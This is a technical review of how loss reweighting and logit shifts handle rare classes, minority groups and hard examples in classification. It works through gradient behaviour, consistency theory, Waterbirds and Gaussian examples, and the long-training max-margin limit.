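# Logit Shifting and Loss Reweighting for Minority Groups and Hard Examples in Classification

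## The two corrections and what each does to one example

Classification assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. A classifier learns from labelled examples and tends to do badly on cases that are rare among them, such as a disease that few patients had or a bird in an unusual setting. Two corrections to training are common. Loss reweighting multiplies the penalty on rare or hard examples by a number greater than one. A logit shift adds an offset to the model's score for each class during training, usually the logarithm of that class's frequency. Both give rare examples more influence on training, but their effects differ even on a single example.

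### Logits, softmax and the decision boundary

For an input x, a classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores, f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on, are the logits, and the model predicts the class with the highest one. In a neural network the last layer usually produces them. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of features, and the logit for a class is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant, the bias. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

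p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_d exp(f_d)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the true label y. The loss is close to 0 when p_y is near 1, about 0.69 when p_y is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p_y is 0.01. Plain training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average of this loss over the training set.

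The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their logits are equal. In a linear model, it is a line or a plane. Changing a bias shifts it, and changing the weights can also rotate it. The margin m of an example is its true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, so it is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. With two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−m)).

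Plain training favours common classes from its first step. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples come from a rare class and the rest from a common one, and an untrained model gives both classes a probability of ½. Each example pushes its own class's logit up with force ½ and the other's down with force ½. The rare class's logit gets a total push of 25 up and 475 down, a net of −450, while the common class's gets a net of +450. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for a simplified starting state in which all features are equal. They show that the net push on a class is proportional to its size minus the average class size, and note that this result covers only the start of training.

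### Rare classes, minority groups and hard examples

Waterbirds, a standard test set, helps separate three things that are easily confused. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, about 95% of each type appear on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts, and the totals below are added here.

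| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

Waterbirds are the rarer class, but the imbalance is mild, since they make up 23% of the images. Waterbirds on land are a minority group, meaning a combination of label and attribute, and make up only 1.2%. The background is a spurious attribute. It correlates with the label in training, but *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the validation and test sets. A model can therefore do very well in training by using the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the ordinary way until it classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group.

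Balancing the classes does not balance the groups. If every waterbird image counts 3.3 times, the two classes have equal total weight, but waterbirds on water still outnumber waterbirds on land by 19 to 1. The usual measures of success also differ in whether they use classes or groups. Balanced error is the average of the class error rates, with each class weighted equally, while worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

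A hard example is one that the model gets wrong or barely gets right, whether or not its class is rare. Wu (2023), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance in Machine Learning*, considers two equally common classes, one more spread out than the other. Even the best linear classifier makes more errors on the spread-out class. A rare class can also be easy to classify. In Wu's illustration with lions, tigers, cats and doves, the doves are few but so unlike the other animals that their scarcity does no harm.

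Many methods nevertheless use hardness as a stand-in for group membership, because labelling the background of every photograph is expensive. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the assumption behind these methods, which is that a model trained in the standard way relies on the spurious attribute, so the examples it misclassifies probably belong to a minority group. That is a reasonable guess for a duck in a bamboo forest. But a blurred duck on a lake or a landbird with the wrong label is also hard, and neither has to come from a minority group.

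### One formula for both corrections

Let example i have input x_i and true label y_i. Both corrections fit into one loss:

loss_i = −w_i · log softmax(f(x_i) + s_i), evaluated at y_i

Here w_i is a positive number, and s_i is a list of offsets, one per class. Setting w_i = 1 and s_i = 0 gives plain training.

Loss reweighting keeps s_i at zero and changes w_i. A common choice for w_i is one divided by the frequency of the example's class. This gives a weight of 20 to a class that makes up 5% of the data and 1.05 to the other 95%, a ratio of 19. Using weights of 19 and 1 instead would change only the overall size of the training steps, because the ratio is the same. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) treats weights as copies, describing the reweighted loss as if each example of a class appeared as many times as the other class has members. With 50 rare examples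 and 950 common ones, each rare example gets 950 copies and each common one gets 50, so both classes total 47,500.

A logit shift keeps w_i at 1 and changes s_i. If the offset is the logarithm of class frequency, the 5% class receives log 0.05 = −3.00 and the other class log 0.95 = −0.05. During training, this lowers the rare class's logit by 2.94 relative to the common class's, so the model has to learn a higher logit for the rare class to compensate. Prediction uses f(x) without the offset, so the rare class keeps its higher logit and the boundary lies further towards the common class than after plain training.

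The signs are easy to get wrong because the same log frequencies can also be applied after training, with the opposite sign. A post-hoc shift *subtracts* them from the logits of a plainly trained model, which raises the rare class by 3.00 and the common one by 0.05. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2021) shows why this corrects in the same direction as adding them during training. Training with an offset fits the sum g = f + s to the data, just as plain training would fit an ordinary model g, and the prediction then comes from f = g − s. Adding the offset in training and subtracting it again afterwards therefore corrects twice, which Menon and colleagues expect to do harm.

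The sign of an offset can mean different things in different formulas, so it is worth checking in each paper. In the two-class formula in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, by Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues, a positive offset on the minority is a handicap. Their formula for many classes follows the convention used above, where a negative offset is the handicap.

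### The pull of one example

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a model in small steps that lower the loss. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin measures how strongly one example influences these steps. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at t = 0.

With two classes and a weight w, the loss is w·log(1 + exp(−m)). Differentiating with respect to m gives a gradient of size

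w · sigmoid(−m).

Now suppose a shift handicaps the true label by h, meaning that the rival's offset exceeds the true label's by h. The margin inside the loss becomes m − h, the loss is log(1 + exp(h − m)), and the gradient has size

sigmoid(h − m).

On a plot of an example's gradient size against its margin, the weight stretches the curve upwards and the shift moves it to the right. A weight of 19 makes the gradient 19 times as large at every margin. A shift of 2.94 never makes the gradient larger than that of a badly misclassified example in plain training, but it keeps the gradient large up to a higher margin. The gradient falls to one half at a margin of 2.94, instead of at zero as in plain training.

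For a 5% minority, reweighting could use w = 19 for minority examples and w = 1 for majority examples. Logit shifting could instead use handicaps of h = +2.94 and h = −2.94 respectively, where the negative handicap gives majority examples a head start.

| Margin | Weights: minority | Weights: majority | Ratio | Shift: minority | Shift: majority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 18.95 | 0.998 | 19 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.05 |
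| 0 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.0025 | 19 | 0.045 | 0.00013 | 345 |

At a margin of zero, where an untrained model starts, both corrections give each minority example 19 times the pull of a majority example, which exactly cancels the initial push against the rare class. Under weights, 50 minority examples pull with 9.5 each and 950 majority examples with 0.5 each, for a total of 475 on either side. Under the shift, the total is 47.5 on either side. Because this pull is ten times weaker, the same learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient in each step) produces smaller steps at first.

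At a margin of 6 the minority pulls are nearly equal, 0.047 and 0.045, and the gap between the methods comes almost entirely from the majority. A weight of 1 leaves a majority example's pull unchanged, whereas a head start of 2.94 shrinks it, as if the example were more safely classified than it is. For large margins sigmoid(h − m) is close to exp(h)·exp(−m), so the shift acts like a weight of 19 on the minority and 1/19 on the majority, and the ratio of minority to majority pull approaches 19² = 361. For badly misclassified examples the ratio approaches 1, so the shift hardly distinguishes minority from majority.

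The other practical difference is that a weight can multiply a gradient without limit, while a shift never takes the pull above 1, however large h is. With w = 1,000, an example pulls up to a thousand times as hard as before, even if its label is wrong. *A Unified Generalization Analysis of Re-Weighting and Logit-Adjustment for Imbalanced Learning* (2023) lists difficult and unstable optimisation among the known drawbacks of heavy weights, which is unsurprising given the formula.

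The gradients on one example don't determine where training ends up. With unlimited data, the two corrections can share an optimum even though their gradients differ. When a model fits its training data perfectly, the effect of the weights fades over long training, as *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) recounts.

### What papers call "logit adjustment"

The term "logit adjustment" covers several procedures. Menon and colleagues use it for both an offset in the training loss and a post-hoc shift, while Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, use it only for the post-hoc version. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) also includes multiplicative and angular changes. Claims about logit adjustment are therefore hard to compare without knowing which procedure they concern.

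A class-level shift is the same for every example. On Waterbirds, adding the log class frequencies lowers the waterbird logit relative to the landbird logit by log(3,682/1,113) = 1.20, whatever the background. The loss with this shift is also called Balanced Softmax. Zhu and colleagues note that it equals the loss of Menon and colleagues when the offset is the log frequency with no multiplier.

A per-example shift depends on the input. Liu and colleagues use the logarithm of a group's frequency, so a photograph with a land background gets offsets from the land column of the counts. These lower the waterbird logit by log(3,498/56) = 4.13 relative to the landbird logit. On a water background, the offsets lower the landbird logit by log(1,057/184) = 1.75 relative to the waterbird logit. The class-level shift lowers the waterbird logit on both backgrounds, even though a water background already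 favours waterbirds. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) distinguishes methods that use the joint frequency of label and attribute from methods that use the frequency of the label given the attribute. When the attribute of each example is known, both give the same loss, because their offsets differ only by the log frequency of the attribute, which is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax.

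The offset can also come from a second, auxiliary model, whose log-probabilities the loss adds to the main model's logits. This is often called "product of experts", because adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. But *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses that name for a form of loss reweighting that divides each example's loss by a power of the auxiliary model's confidence.

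A post-hoc shift is applied after training, so it moves the decision boundary without changing the features the network has learned. According to Zhu and colleagues, its success depends on how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. An offset in the training loss can also change the features.

All these offsets have a fixed size, so their effect depends on the scale of the logits. If training multiplies a linear model's weights and bias by ten, the decision boundary does not move, but a margin of 6 becomes 60, and an offset of 2.94 falls from about half the margin to about a twentieth of it. A shift scaled by the norm of the weights grows with them and stays in proportion to the margin. Such a shift arises when an adversary may alter each input coordinate by up to ε. In the analysis in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*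 (2021), the worst such change lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Scale also matters in classifiers that compute logits as a cosine similarity times a scale factor. With a scale of 30, adding 0.1 to the cosine raises the logit by 3, while 0.1 added after scaling raises it by only 0.1. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) warns that the two are not interchangeable.

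Logit scaling multiplies the logits rather than shifting them. Suppose the loss halves the margin m of every minority example. The gradient becomes ½·sigmoid(−m/2), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero, compared with 0.5 for the majority. Scaling therefore favours the majority at first, as Kini and colleagues point out. At a margin of 6, the minority gradient is 9.6 times the majority gradient, and at 20 it is about 11,000 times as large. With the fixed shift, the ratio would level off near 361.

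Two versions of scaling are in use, and Behnia, Kini and colleagues (2023) distinguish them in *On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations for Label-Imbalanced Data*. Label-based scaling multiplies all of an example's logits by a factor set by its label, so every logit of a waterbird photograph is scaled equally. Class-based scaling multiplies each logit by a factor set by that logit's class, so the waterbird logit gets the same factor in every photograph, including photographs of landbirds. The class-based version is usually called "class-dependent temperature". Mor and Carmon found three names for the label-based version in the literature ("label dependent temperature", "importance tempering" and "margin scaling") and chose a fourth, "margin adjustment".

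## Theory with unlimited data: when weights and shifts give the same boundary

Weights and shifts affect training on each example differently, but they can produce the same classifier when data are unlimited and the model is fully flexible, able to set its logits at each input independently. Training then splits into a separate problem for each input, and each problem has an exact solution. Real models are less flexible, and even a linear model is enough to show where the two corrections differ.

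### The best logits at one input

Let P(y|x) be the true probability of class y at input x. With unlimited data, the average corrected loss at x is

L(x) = −Σ_y P(y|x) · w(x,y) · log q_y, with q = softmax(f(x) + s(x))

The weight may depend on both the input and the label, and each class's offset may depend on the input. A sum of the form −Σ a_y log q_y, where the a_y are positive and the q_y add up to one, is smallest when each q_y is proportional to a_y. The best q_y is therefore proportional to P(y|x)·w(x,y). Taking logarithms and moving the offset to the other side gives

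f_y(x) = log P(y|x) + log w(x,y) − s_y(x) + C(x)

The term C(x) is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the prediction. A weight of w on a label therefore has the same effect on the optimum as an offset of −log w on that label's logit. For a class y with frequency π_y, the usual weight of 1/π_y and the usual offset of log π_y both add −log π_y to the logit that plain training would give.

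Suppose one of two classes makes up 5% of the data and has a 20% chance of being the right answer at some input. Plain training gives it odds of 1 to 4, so the model predicts the common class. Inverse-frequency weights multiply those odds by 19, giving 4.75 to 1, or 83%. Offsets of −3.00 and −0.05 raise the rare class's logit, relative to the common one's, from −1.39 to 1.56, which is also 83%. This is the probability the rare class would have if the two classes were equally common. Adding the offsets back or subtracting the log weights recovers the real 20%.

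A weight that doesn't depend on the label multiplies every term of L(x) by the same number, so it doesn't change the best logits. For example, giving every photograph with a land background ten times the weight would have no effect on a fully flexible model. Weights for hard examples usually do depend on the label, because the label determines whether the auxiliary model was wrong. If the auxiliary model predicts "waterbird" for a photograph and misclassified examples get a weight of 5, then at that input the label "landbird" has a weight of 5 and "waterbird" a weight of 1. This weighting is equivalent to a per-example shift, with an offset of −log 5 = −1.61 on the landbird logit.

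### Two Gaussians and a 5% minority

A one-dimensional example shows what this does to a boundary. Let the common class follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred at −1 and the rare class one centred at +1, both with variance 1, and let the rare class make up 5% of the data. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is 2x, so the log-odds of the rare class are

2x + log(0.05/0.95) = 2x − 2.94

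Plain training puts the boundary where the log-odds equal zero, at x = 1.47. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives the general formula for the boundary, log((1−τ)/τ)/(μ₁−μ₀) + (μ₀+μ₁)/2, where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class centres and τ is the rare class's share of the data. Here the boundary lies beyond the centre of the rare class, so the model misses most rare examples. Either correction adds 2.94 to the log-odds and moves the boundary to x = 0.

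| Correction | Boundary | Error, common class | Error, rare class | Balanced error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 0.7% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 4.0% |
| Weights or shift | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Both at full strength | −1.47 | 68.2% | 0.7% | 34.4% | 64.8% |

The correction halves the balanced error but quadruples the overall error, so it makes sense only when missing a rare example matters more than a false alarm. Applying both corrections at full strength moves the boundary too far, by the same amount that plain training leaves it short.

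### Which mixtures of weights and offsets are consistent

A loss is Fisher consistent for balanced error if minimising it, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, also minimises the balanced error. The best classifier by that measure picks the class with the largest P(y|x)/π_y. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, had already proved that two methods reach it under mild conditions: balancing the loss, and applying a suitable threshold to estimated probabilities. In the paper on logit adjustment, Menon and colleagues show that weights and offsets can also share the work. Choose any positive number δ_y for each class, and use

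weight δ_y/π_y and offset log δ_y

Substituting the weights δ_y/π_y and offsets log δ_y into the formula for the best logits gives log P(y|x) + log δ_y − log π_y − log δ_y, which simplifies to log P(y|x) − log π_y. Setting every δ_y to 1 gives pure weighting, and setting δ_y = π_y gives the pure shift. With δ_y = √π_y, the weights and the shift each supply half of the −log π_y correction. For a 5% minority, the ratio of the weights is then √19 ≈ 4.36, and the rare class's offset is 1.47 lower than the common class's. The theorem uses pairwise margins, log(δ_y′/δ_y), which equal the rival class's offset minus the true class's offset.

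For two classes, Menon and colleagues also derive the exact condition that any combination of weights w and handicaps h must meet. In the notation used here, with π the rare class's share, it is

[w_rare · sigmoid(h_rare)] / [w_common · sigmoid(h_common)] = (1 − π)/π

The left side is the ratio of the two gradients at a margin of zero. A fully flexible model puts its boundary where the gradients from the two classes cancel. To minimise balanced error, the boundary must lie where the rare class has a probability of 5%. Common examples outnumber rare ones there by 19 to 1, so each rare example's gradient must be 19 times as large. Gradients at other margins are not part of this condition, so weights and shifts can differ widely there and still give the same boundary.

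Some earlier margin losses fail this test. Cao and colleagues proposed in 2019 a handicap that depends only on the true class and grows as π_y^(−1/4). With a constant of one, the handicap is 2.11 for a 5% class and 1.01 for the 95% class. The pulls at zero are then 0.89 and 0.73, so their ratio is 1.22 instead of 19. In the Gaussian example, a fully flexible model would move its boundary only from 1.47 to 1.37. A larger constant would not help, because any positive handicap gives a pull between ½ and 1, which keeps the ratio below 2. A loss by Tan and colleagues (2020) uses only the rival's frequency. In the version that Menon and colleagues test, the margin is the logarithm of that frequency. The ratio is then 10.2 and the boundary is at 0.31, much closer but still off. A simulation by Menon and colleagues agrees with the theory.

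This objection to those losses is weaker than it may seem. Cao and colleagues proved a guarantee for separable data, where consistency is not the issue, and Menon and colleagues point out that a suitable post-hoc correction can repair the bias of any loss in the family. Menon and colleagues also note that as cross-entropy approaches the hinge loss used in support vector machines, any fixed positive margins drop out of the condition, and the weights alone determine whether the loss is consistent.

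The size of the offset matters too. Many papers use τ·log π_y and tune the multiplier τ. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, prove that the loss is inconsistent for every τ other than 1. In the Gaussian example the boundary lies at 1.47·(1 − τ), so τ = 2 overshoots to −1.47. Menon and colleagues tune τ in their post-hoc method because a neural network's probabilities are often wrong, and rescaling can partly compensate.

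The right offset also depends on the loss. Cortes and colleagues study a generalised cross-entropy with a parameter q between 0 and 1, which is less affected by wrong labels than ordinary cross-entropy. At its optimum the logits equal log P(y|x)/(1 − q), so the offset must be log π_y/(1 − q), which is twice the usual offset when q = ½.

### Costs, base rates and thresholds

Work on unequal costs arrived at the same correspondence from another direction. Suppose a miss, meaning a rare example that the model calls common, costs more than a false alarm. As Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, explain, the cheapest policy is to predict the rare class whenever its probability is at least

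p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, p* is 1/20, or 5%. In the Gaussian example, the rare class reaches that probability at x = 0. Minimising balanced error with a 5% minority is therefore equivalent to making a miss cost 19 times as much as a false alarm. Ling and Sheng call class frequencies and costs interchangeable, since doubling the share of the rare class has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing it. They also argue that imbalance is a problem only when costs differ or when class frequencies differ between training and use. Otherwise, always predicting the common class may be the right choice.

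*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proved that one can get such a threshold from a learner that always uses ½ by multiplying the number of common examples by p*/(1 − p*). Here that factor is 1/19, which turns 950 examples into 50. Weighting the examples works as well as deleting some of them. Elkan nevertheless recommended training on the original data and choosing the threshold afterwards, which is a post-hoc shift in the terms used here, because rebalancing has little effect on what standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees learn. For one tree-splitting rule, Elkan showed that the class balance has no effect on the choice of splits, although the later pruning is very sensitive to it.

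Elkan also gave a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, which in terms of odds is the multiplication by 19 used above. It assumes that the class shares change but the mix of examples within each class does not. Waterbirds breaks this assumption because the mix of backgrounds within each class differs between training and testing, so no constant correction per class can be exactly right.

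### Parallel moves and tilts in a linear model

A linear model with two classes computes the log-odds of the rare class as a + b·x, where a is the intercept and b holds the slopes. A class-level shift adds a constant s to this during training. If nothing restricts the intercept, training gives the same slopes as plain training and an intercept that differs by −s, which cancels the shift. The boundary moves parallel to itself, as it would after a change of threshold. This holds for any amount of data, provided plain training has an optimum. Menon and colleagues expect no difference between applying the shift in the loss and applying it after training when the training problem is convex, as it is for a linear model.

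The same substitution works at every step of gradient descent. Training with an offset of s and a starting bias of b follows the same path as plain training with a starting bias of b + s, provided no penalty acts on the bias. For a neural network with free output biases, training with a class-level shift is therefore equivalent to plain training from a different starting bias, followed by a post-hoc shift. The starting bias can still matter because a network has many local minima. Menon and colleagues expect training with the shift and applying it only afterwards to lead to different minima.

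Weights change how much each region of the data counts, so they can also change the slopes, depending on whether the model has the right form. If two Gaussian classes have the same covariance, their true log-odds are linear, and *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* proves that changing the class shares then moves only the intercept. In a simulation in the same paper, a reweighted logistic regression (the standard linear model for two classes) gave probabilities close to those of an unweighted one with only its intercept changed. Changing only the intercept does not alter how inputs rank by their probability of belonging to the rare class, so a measure that depends only on this ranking does not improve.

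Weights and shifts can also undo class balancing, as in King and Zeng's study of wars between countries. Their data had 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. To save work, a researcher can collect all the wars and a small sample of the peaceful pairs, but a model fitted to that sample will overstate the risk of war. Prior correction fits the model without weights and then changes only the intercept. If the sample has equal numbers of wars and peaceful pairs, it subtracts log(302,772/1,042) = 5.67. Weighting instead gives each peaceful pair 291 times the weight of a war during fitting. Both methods recover the right probabilities if the model's form is right. If the form is wrong and the sample is large, weighting can do better, and King and Zeng generally preferred it because social scientists' models are often wrong.

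Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, give an example in which rebalancing reverses a conclusion. In an imaginary population, half the people eat oatmeal and 10% have a family history of a rare disease. The table gives the true log-odds of the disease, with probabilities in brackets.

| | No family history | Family history |
|---|---|---|
| No oatmeal | −5 (0.7%) | −4 (1.8%) |
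| Oatmeal | −10 (0.005%) | −1 (27%) |

Oatmeal protects most people but harms those with a family history. A linear model with one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history cannot represent both effects. Fitted to the whole population, it gives oatmeal a coefficient of +1.4, so oatmeal appears to raise the risk. Fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it gives −0.83. With unlimited data, balancing weights also give −0.83, because they produce the same slopes as balanced sampling. A class-level shift after plain training changes only the intercept, so the coefficient stays at +1.4.

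Fithian and Hastie explain the reversal by the fact that logistic regression fits most closely where probabilities are near ½, because a change in the log-odds changes the probability most there. In the full population, only people with a family history are anywhere near that range. Rebalancing raises all the log-odds by about 4, which takes the risk for people with neither oatmeal nor family history from 0.7% to about a quarter. The large group without a family history now influences the fit much more, and in that group oatmeal is protective.

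This is also the best argument for weights when a model has the wrong form. A weighted model fits most closely near the boundary it will use, whereas a shifted model fits most closely near the plain boundary and then moves that boundary, at the same angle, to a place where the fit may be poor. But a closer fit near the boundary doesn't guarantee a better model. In the oatmeal example, the weighted model is right only about people without a family history, and the plain model is right only about people with one. At the balanced threshold, both models flag only the people with a family history, so the weights change the ranking and the apparent effect of oatmeal but not the final labels.

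When a linear model cannot separate the data, the class-level shift keeps the same slopes as plain training, while weights can change them. This is nearly the opposite of the common claim that shifts change the solution and weights do not.

### What weighting costs when the model is right

If the model has the right form, both corrections approach the same boundary as data accumulate, but weights make the estimate noisier. King and Zeng describe the loss of efficiency as real but "not large". The loss depends on what is being estimated. In the Gaussian example, by the standard large-sample formulas, the variance of the slope is about 1.7 times as large under balancing weights as under a shift, so a weighted fit needs about 1.7 times as many examples to estimate the slope equally well. The variance of the boundary's position is only about 5% larger.

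Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, study data such as advertisement clicks, where the common class is too large to store. They keep every rare example and keep each common example with a probability ρ(x) that depends on the input. The resulting bias can be corrected by weighting each common example by 1/ρ(x) or by adding an offset of −log ρ(x) to the log-odds of the rare class. They prove that, if the model is right, the offset never gives a larger variance than the weights and has the smallest variance in a broad class of estimators. The two are equally good when the common examples kept still vastly outnumber the rare ones.

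The difference arises because there is no limit on how much a heavily weighted example can influence the estimates. A common example that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering the sample gets a weight of 1,000, whereas the corresponding offset is only 6.9. Wang and colleagues also prove that, when one class is very rare, the precision of the estimates depends on the number of rare examples and hardly at all on the total, so neither correction can make up for having only a few rare examples.

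### Guarantees for restricted models

Fisher consistency assumes a model that can represent any function. Cortes and colleagues studied restricted classes of models, and their results favour weights. They bound how far a model's balanced error can exceed the best in its model class when its training loss exceeds the minimum by t. If p is the share of the rarest class, the bound is √(2t)/p for the shift and √(2t)/√p for weights. When that share is 1%, the factor multiplying √(2t) is 100 for the shift and 10 for weights. The bound for the shift also requires that the model can produce any combination of logits at each input, so only the bound for weights still applies when the size of the logits is limited.

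Their counterexample has two features. The first, x₁, is uniform between 0 and 1. The second, x₂, has mean x₁ in the rare class and −x₁ in the common class, with standard deviation x₁ in both. The rare class makes up one eighth of the data. The model is linear, with weight vectors of a fixed length and no intercept. The best boundary for balanced error is x₂ = 0. The weighted loss finds this boundary, but the shifted loss gives one at an angle to it. The true log density ratio is 2x₂/x₁, which no linear model can match, so training can only approximate it. Balancing weights make the two classes mirror images of each other, so the best approximation is symmetric about x₂ = 0. The shift leaves the classes unequal, and the model has no intercept to absorb the offset.

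These results are upper bounds, so they do not establish that weights give lower error in practice. In the same paper's image experiments, the shifted loss beat plain class weights. Both bounds also include a term that is zero when the model class contains the best possible model and usually positive otherwise. Neither correction is therefore guaranteed to bring a linear model of the wrong form to the lowest balanced error it could achieve.

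### Offsets that vary with the input

An intercept can cancel an offset only if it is the same for every example. The group offsets for Waterbirds differ by 5.88 between land and water backgrounds, so a linear model could cancel them only through a feature that encodes the background, whose coefficient would have to change by that amount. Unlike a class-level shift, a per-example shift can therefore reduce the model's reliance on the spurious attribute, and it also tilts the boundary.

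Fithian and Hastie use an offset of this kind to correct for sampling hard examples. They first fit a pilot model that estimates the probability p̃(x) of the rare class. They then keep each example with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it, which is 1 − p̃(x) for a rare example and p̃(x) for a common one. This sampling subtracts the pilot's log-odds from the true log-odds at every input. Since the pilot is linear, a new linear model fitted to the kept examples can account for the change through its slopes and intercept, and adding the pilot's coefficients back undoes it. If the pilot converges to the best linear fit for the full population, so does the corrected model, even when the linear form is wrong. When the form is right, the corrected model's variance is exactly twice that of a fit to all the data, however few examples are kept.

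Without the last step, which adds the pilot's coefficients back, a new model trained with a perfect pilot would learn log-odds of zero everywhere, because the sampling would have removed all the signal. Weighting each example by an auxiliary model's error has the same effect, by the correspondence between weights and shifts. Such weights help against a spurious attribute only to the extent that the auxiliary model has learned that attribute and little else.

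## Theory for perfectly fitted training data: which corrections survive long training

With unlimited data, classes usually overlap, and a correction determines how the model trades errors on one class against errors on another. But large neural networks often have enough parameters to classify every training example correctly, including rare ones, which leaves no training errors to trade. Many boundaries then fit the data perfectly, and the training method determines which one the model reaches. For a linear model trained on such data by gradient descent for long enough, neither loss weights nor fixed logit shifts affect the final boundary.

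### Why the boundary approaches the max-margin classifier

Cross-entropy falls as an example's margin grows, but it never reaches zero. If a linear model with weight vector w separates the data, doubling w doubles every margin and lowers the loss without moving the boundary, so no finite w minimizes the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent drives the loss to zero and the length of w, ‖w‖, to infinity. The boundary depends only on the direction of w, which converges.

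Each margin is m_i = ‖w‖·d_i, where d_i is the example's distance from the boundary. For a large margin, the loss and the size of its gradient are both close to exp(−m_i). When ‖w‖ = 10, the gradient for an example at distance 1 is about 22,000 times as large as for one at distance 2, and this ratio keeps growing with ‖w‖. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, influence the direction of w. Soudry and colleagues prove that this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which is the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The support vector machine (SVM) is the classical method for finding this classifier.

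The direction of w converges very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but for almost all datasets the gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving the gap can require squaring the number of steps. The theorem also treats an intercept as one more weight, which means it counts towards the length of w. The usual SVM leaves the intercept out of that length and can give a slightly different boundary.

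### Loss weights and fixed shifts fade together

Byrd and Lipton (2019) found experimentally that loss weights lose their effect when a network separates its training data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this for linear models by showing that gradient descent converges to the same max-margin direction under any bounded positive weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a short argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example such a weight has the same effect as repeating it that many times, and repeating examples does not change which ones lie nearest the boundary.

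The exponential tail of the loss explains how the weight gets absorbed:

w·exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

Weighting an example by 19 offsets a margin difference of log 19 = 2.94. Once training has made the example's margin larger than an unweighted example's by that amount, its gradient is no larger than the unweighted example's. A difference of 2.94 is substantial when margins are around 5 but almost negligible when they are around 500.

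A fixed shift during training has the same long-run effect as a loss weight, because at large margins a handicap of h acts like a weight of exp(h). For a class-level shift, this also follows from the equivalence with plain training from a different starting bias, since training reaches the same limit from any starting point. Mor and Carmon therefore study the post-hoc shift, which still moves the boundary if its size suits the trained model's logits.

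The focal loss, a popular loss for hard examples, multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the true label. This reduces the weight of examples that the model already classifies confidently. Mor and Carmon point out that the focal loss also leads to the max-margin classifier. When the margin m is large, the loss still decays exponentially, roughly as exp(−(γ + 1)m), at the same rate for every class.

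A model trained on just two examples shows the timing. The rare example is at x = 1 and the common one is at x = −1. The model has logit ax + b and is trained from zero in very small steps. The rare margin is u = a + b and the common margin is v = a − b. The two margins grow independently, and the boundary lies at −(u − v)/(u + v). Plain training keeps the boundary at 0, while a correction in favour of the rare class should move it towards −1. The table gives the exact solution for four corrections, with time measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate. The weights are 19 and 1, the shift uses handicaps of +2.94 and −2.94, and the scaling multiplies the rare margin by 1/3 inside the loss.

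| Correction | First step | Time 10 | Time 1,000 | Time 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | −0.90 | −0.34 | −0.16 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Fixed shift | −0.90 | −0.78 | −0.39 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Scaling | +0.50 | +0.06 | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| Scaling and shift | −0.73 | −0.78 | −0.68 | −0.60 | −0.50 |

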